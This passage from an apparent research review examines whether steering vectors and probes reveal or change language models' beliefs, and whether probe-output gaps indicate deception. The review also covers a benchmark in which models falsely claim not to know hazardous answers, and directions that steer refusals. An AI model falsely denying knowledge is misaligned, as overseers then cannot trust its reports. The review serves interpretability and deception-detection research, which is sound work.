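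Steering a token can't change the activations on earlier tokens, because information in the network moves only to later tokens and later layers. Suppose a prompt states that Chicago is in Canada, and a researcher adds a truth vector at layer 15 on "Canada" and the full stop. The activations on "Chicago" stay the same in every layer, and so do the weights. Whatever the model retrieved at the city's name is still available at later tokens. If the prompt then asks which country Chicago is in, the model can draw on those activations or retrieve the fact again from the new mention of the name. But it can also draw on the steered full stop, so its answer may not match the fact.

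A model can also learn facts before it develops anything like a true-or-false verdict. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on sequences of two subjects, each followed by its attribute, with both attributes either correct or random. They looked for a signal separating true from false at the first attribute, where a pair can first be wrong, and at the second subject, where predicting the second attribute depends on it. The models memorized the facts first and separated true from false only later in training.

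### When probes and outputs disagree

The last two links can conflict even without steering. By 2023, several papers had reported that probes classified statements as true or false slightly more accurately than the models' own answers did, and some compared the gap to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested that interpretation on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one of its examples, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a 70% probability, while a probe on its activations gives a 90% probability that "yes" is incorrect.

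They sorted disagreements between the output and the probe into three categories. In confabulation, the output gives a wrong answer high probability, while the probe's estimate is near 50%. In "deception", the output gives a wrong answer high probability, while the probe gives the right answer high probability. In heterogeneity, the probe and the output are each more accurate on different questions. They took the word "deception" from earlier papers and did not mean that the models intended to mislead anyone.

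Most disagreements between the probe and the model's output were confabulation or heterogeneity. Confident contradictions ("deception") were rare on two of the three datasets. They were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. Even there, the probe was often wrong too. A model might also score 50.4% by giving nearly the same answer to every claim, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably have changed the result.

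The probes also had an advantage, since they learned from many labelled examples while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and less accurate by 1.7 points on the third. A probe's disagreement with a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the model had stored the correct answer.

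The case is stronger when researchers have checked separately that the model knows the answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, even though they have been shown to know them. For Llama-3.3-70B, the paper compares 78 false denials with 112 honest ones, all worded "I do not know the answer."

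They built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and put the same denials after both. This direction separated false denials from honest ones in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. Where it worked, the activations differed although the words were the same. But the false and honest denials answered different questions, which may explain some of the difference. The truth could also be recovered from Jayabahu's lying models, but the prompt had stated it.

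### A changed report with the facts intact

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed a late step in how models produce an answer, then checked the earlier steps. They gave the models a one-sentence document, such as "The capital of France is Tokyo", and told them to use any relevant document even if it conflicted with their own knowledge. The models answered "Tokyo". The researchers then asked whether that answer came from the document ("context") or from the models' own knowledge ("knowledge").

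After the answer and before this last question, the researchers changed the value vectors on the tokens of the first question and its answer. These vectors contain the information that later tokens take from those positions. To get the steering direction, the researchers took the average value vector when the document supported the answer and subtracted the average when the document was irrelevant. They computed the direction from some kinds of fact and tested it on others.

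At a strength of 3, steering reversed 98.9% to 100% of OLMo-3-7B's and Qwen3-8B's reports of where an answer came from, while random directions of the same length reversed at most 1.1%. For example, a model that had taken "Tokyo" from a document reported that the answer came from its own knowledge. When the researchers continued from the same steered state with other requests, the models still repeated the answer, quoted the document correctly, and in every case retrieved "Tokyo" from it.

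When the researchers deleted the document or replaced it with an irrelevant one after the model had answered, no report changed in any of four models. With a replaced document, the models could quote the new text but still reported "context".

These reports concern the source of an answer rather than its truth, and the researchers checked facts in the prompt rather than in the weights. Still, after reversing the report, they asked for the underlying facts while the steering was in place, a step that the truth-steering experiments lack.

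### Swapping a city or adding a truth vector

Marks and Tegmark's swaps between Toronto and Chicago replaced different information depending on their position in the statement. A swap at the city's name (their group (a)) replaces the information about which city it is. A swap at the end of the statement (group (b)), where they later added the truth vector, replaces whatever the model has computed about the whole statement. The next table shows the labels to expect if a swap at the name and a truth vector at the end both work perfectly.

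| Statement | Toronto's activations replace Chicago's | Truth vector added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago is in Canada | FALSE becomes TRUE | FALSE becomes TRUE |
| Chicago is in the United States | TRUE becomes FALSE | Stays TRUE |
| Chicago is in Brazil | Stays FALSE | FALSE becomes TRUE |

The two interventions look the same on the first statement. They differ on the others because the swap brings in a specific city and its location, which the truth vector does not. A model with Toronto's activations swapped in should also name the Canadian dollar as the currency.

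After the swap, the model would be processing Toronto under the name Chicago, and might also place the city on Lake Ontario, so the swap doesn't change its belief about Chicago either. To change only its belief about which country Chicago is in, a researcher would have to replace that one attribute and keep everything else about Chicago the same.

### The argument from content

The same contrast supports a more general argument that a truth vector cannot give a model a specific false belief:

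1. The truth vector is the same for every statement.
2. A belief about where Chicago is names a particular country.
3. Something that is the same for every statement cannot pick out one country over another.
4. So the vector alone cannot make a model believe that Chicago is in Canada.

The first premise is true because of how steering works. A researcher adds the same list of numbers whether the sentence is about Chicago or Spanish vocabulary.

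The second premise needs a qualification, because someone can believe that Chicago is not in the United States without having any other country in mind. But that belief has few consequences, since it doesn't settle which currency Chicago uses or who leads the country it is in. When researchers subtract the vector from "Chicago is in the United States", the label becomes FALSE. Neither the vector nor the sentence supplies another country, so the flip gives no reason to think the model has acquired a new belief about where Chicago is.

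The third premise is also true, but the conclusion depends on the word "alone". When steering flips the model's answer to "Chicago is in Canada" from FALSE to TRUE, the statement has already supplied "Canada". A tick on a questionnaire is the same mark beside every statement, but a tick beside this one conveys something specific about Chicago. Similarly, the vector might combine with activations that already represent Chicago and Canada, and together they could amount to a belief that neither contains on its own.

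There is evidence that a fixed vector can work like this. Afendulev and colleagues also applied their source directions while the models were answering. This changed some answers from the document's value to the stored one (for example, from "Tokyo" to "Paris") or the reverse. The directions came from other kinds of fact, so they could not have contained "Paris". They selected an answer already available in the weights or the prompt. The effect on answers was weaker than the effect on the models' reports, and it depended on the instructions.

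*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) studies a similar direction, which pushes a model towards either its stored answer or the one in the prompt. In one of the cases where this fails, the question is when the military last drafted people, the prompt gives "7th century", and the stored answer is 1973. Without steering, the model answered that it was during the Vietnam War. A strong push towards stored knowledge only made it add that the war ended in 1975. Such a vector cannot supply the exact answer when the model isn't already close to producing it.

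There is less evidence about truth vectors themselves. The closest test is the premise experiment of Schouten and colleagues, in which steering a premise moved the assessment of a separate conclusion by up to ten percentage points. Adarsh and colleagues also steered with background text in the prompt, but they recorded only the labels, so their results don't show whether the vector combined with the text. The argument from content therefore rules out a belief that comes from the vector alone, but not one that the vector and the sentence produce together.

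### A direction for refusing and a direction for being correct

If a truth or correctness vector could supply missing facts, it should turn wrong answers into right ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested for this in Qwen3-1.7B with 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and refused 147. The refusals nearly always began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

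Kazei trained a probe to separate upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, then added the probe's direction once, to the final layer block's output at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each kind. The strengths are multiples of the activation's typical length, and positive values push the model towards refusing.

| Original answer | Outcome | −1.2 | 0 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
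|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Is a refusal overall | 10% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Is a refusal overall | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Becomes a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| Correct | Is still correct | 93% | 100% | 57% | 53% |

The vector controlled the opening of the reply far better than the rest of it. At the highest steering strength, every reply to a question the model had originally answered correctly began like a refusal, but 53% still gave the right fact. When the model had originally been wrong, it often began like a refusal and then gave another wrong answer. Asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), it named Luis Llosa without steering. With steering, it began "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

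Forcing the model to begin with "As", without steering, turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals, close to the 30% under steering. The vector therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing the first word. Steering in the opposite direction made the model attempt questions it had refused, but most of the attempts were wrong. At −1.2, one of three random directions also ended many refusals, so a weaker push gives a fairer comparison. At −0.3, the learned direction left 12 of 30 refusals in place, while the random directions each left 29 or 30.

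Kazei then ran the same kind of test with a correctness direction from layer 18, taken from a probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Kazei steered 30 originally correct and 30 originally wrong answers at six strengths, three positive and three negative.

The direction of the push made almost no difference. The strongest push towards correctness corrected 17% of wrong answers, and an equally strong push away from it also corrected 17%. Between 80% and 83% of correct answers stayed correct under the strongest pushes in either direction. Across all six strengths, only 10 of the 30 wrong answers became right, five of them accounted for most of the corrections, and one became right at every strength. In these cases the model had already been close to the right answer, for example by narrowly missing a famous fact. Kazei found no sign that the vector added knowledge.

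This conflicts with reports, such as Li and colleagues', that steering can make models more truthful. Kazei discusses three differences that might explain the conflict. Li and colleagues tested their model on common misconceptions, where a model may already have the right answer as an alternative. They steered many attention heads, while Kazei steered one point in one layer. Their vector contrasted truthful with untruthful statements, while Kazei's contrasted questions the model gets right with questions it gets wrong. Kazei leaves the question of which difference matters to future work.

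The last difference matters most for interpreting the null result, because Kazei's probe may hardly have measured correctness. It predicted correctness with 82.4% accuracy, but a classifier using only features of the question, including its expected difficulty, reached 80.0%. Steering along a direction that mostly encodes question difficulty would not be expected to make answers correct. Kazei found a much larger correctness signal in Llama 3.2 3B but reports this steering test only for Qwen.

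Sadeghi and Becker got a compatible result from larger models. They took questions that a model got wrong in its main answer but right in at least one of five samples, and steered towards "unknown", a direction for questions the model got wrong in all six answers. Between 3% and 11% of the main answers became correct, compared with 6% to 9% for a random direction. In their view, steering changed answers that were already close calls and did not make the model recall anything. The percentages are rough because each model had only 33 to 71 such questions.

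### Why a good reader can be a poor writer

Kazei's null result might also reflect the kind of direction used, since a trained probe can read a property well and still be a poor tool for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of probes with the difference in means offers an explanation. Their family of directions is

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how much activations vary within the true and the false groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how far the formula ignores that variation. A very large λ gives the direction of Δμ itself. A small λ gives a probe that favours quiet features, those that vary little within each group.

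Suppose Δμ = (3, 1), and the two features have variances of 9 and 0.1 within each group. With λ near 0, the probe is (3/9, 1/0.1) = (0.33, 10). It relies almost entirely on the second feature, which is sensible for reading because that feature separates the groups more cleanly. But if the model's answer responds to movement along Δμ, pushing along the probe is much less effective than pushing along Δμ itself. The cosine between the two directions is 0.35, so a push of the same length moves the activation only 35% as far along Δμ.

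In the three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the corresponding cosines were between 0.25 and 0.46. The probe directions disturbed unrelated text less, so the steering vectors could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. From these numbers alone, Sadeghi and Becker predicted that the truthfulness probe would steer 33% to 38% as strongly as the difference in means. The measured figures were 21% for Llama, 25% for Qwen and 64% for Gemma. The estimate explains why the probes were weak, but not how weak they were in each model.

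Chance correlations can make the problem worse. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, such as a year. If the probe's inputs are uncorrelated directions in the activations, the weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with a target whose variance is 1, which is a correlation of 0.5. Another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0003, a correlation of only 0.03 that could easily be noise. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 3, so the noise gets twelve times the weight of the real signal. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights are about 0.25 and 0.03.

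### A transplant with a known result

To find out whether such a probe can change what a model computes, Emneby and colleagues needed an intervention with a known right answer. They used 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999 and gave Llama-2-7B the text "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit is the decade. They then chose one person as the base and another as the source, and at the last token of the base person's name in layer 8 they changed the activation by

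Δa = (v · a_source − v · a_base) v

Here v is the candidate direction, with length 1. We replace the base person's value along v with the source person's and leave the rest of the base person's activation unchanged. If the base was born in the 1920s and the source in the 1980s, a direction that the model uses for birth years should move the decade digit from 2 towards 8.

They took the probability-weighted average of the ten possible digits and measured its squared distance from the source's decade. The table compares an ordinary probe, a probe with a penalty, and a direction trained directly to make the transplant work.

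| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| No transplant | – | 13.7 |
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on transplants | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probe that read birth years best had no effect on the output. The other two roughly halved the error, though even the best was off by about 2.5 decades (the square root of 6.4). The probe with a penalty also lay within 26.3° of the direction trained on transplants, compared with 84.7° for the probe without one. This agreement is informative because the penalized probe was trained only to read birth years, though the researchers used transplant results to choose its penalty.

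The reading errors in the table come from the same people the researchers used to fit the probes. On new people, the ordinary probe's error was 0.38 and the penalized one's was 0.28, so a routine test would have exposed the problem with the ordinary probe. Such a test would have missed the problem in a second experiment, on a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. There the ordinary probe read the hidden quantity about ten times more accurately than the penalized one on new data, but steering with it had almost no effect.

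The birth-year transplant avoids the objection in the argument from content, because the size of the change depends on the source person and so specifies a decade. It also acts at the name, the first link of the chain, before the model has been asked to judge anything. But Emneby and colleagues measured only the decade, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model would also have changed its estimate of the person's age in 1990. A similar experiment could replace only the part of Chicago's activation that represents its country and then test the label, the currency and the neighbouring cities.
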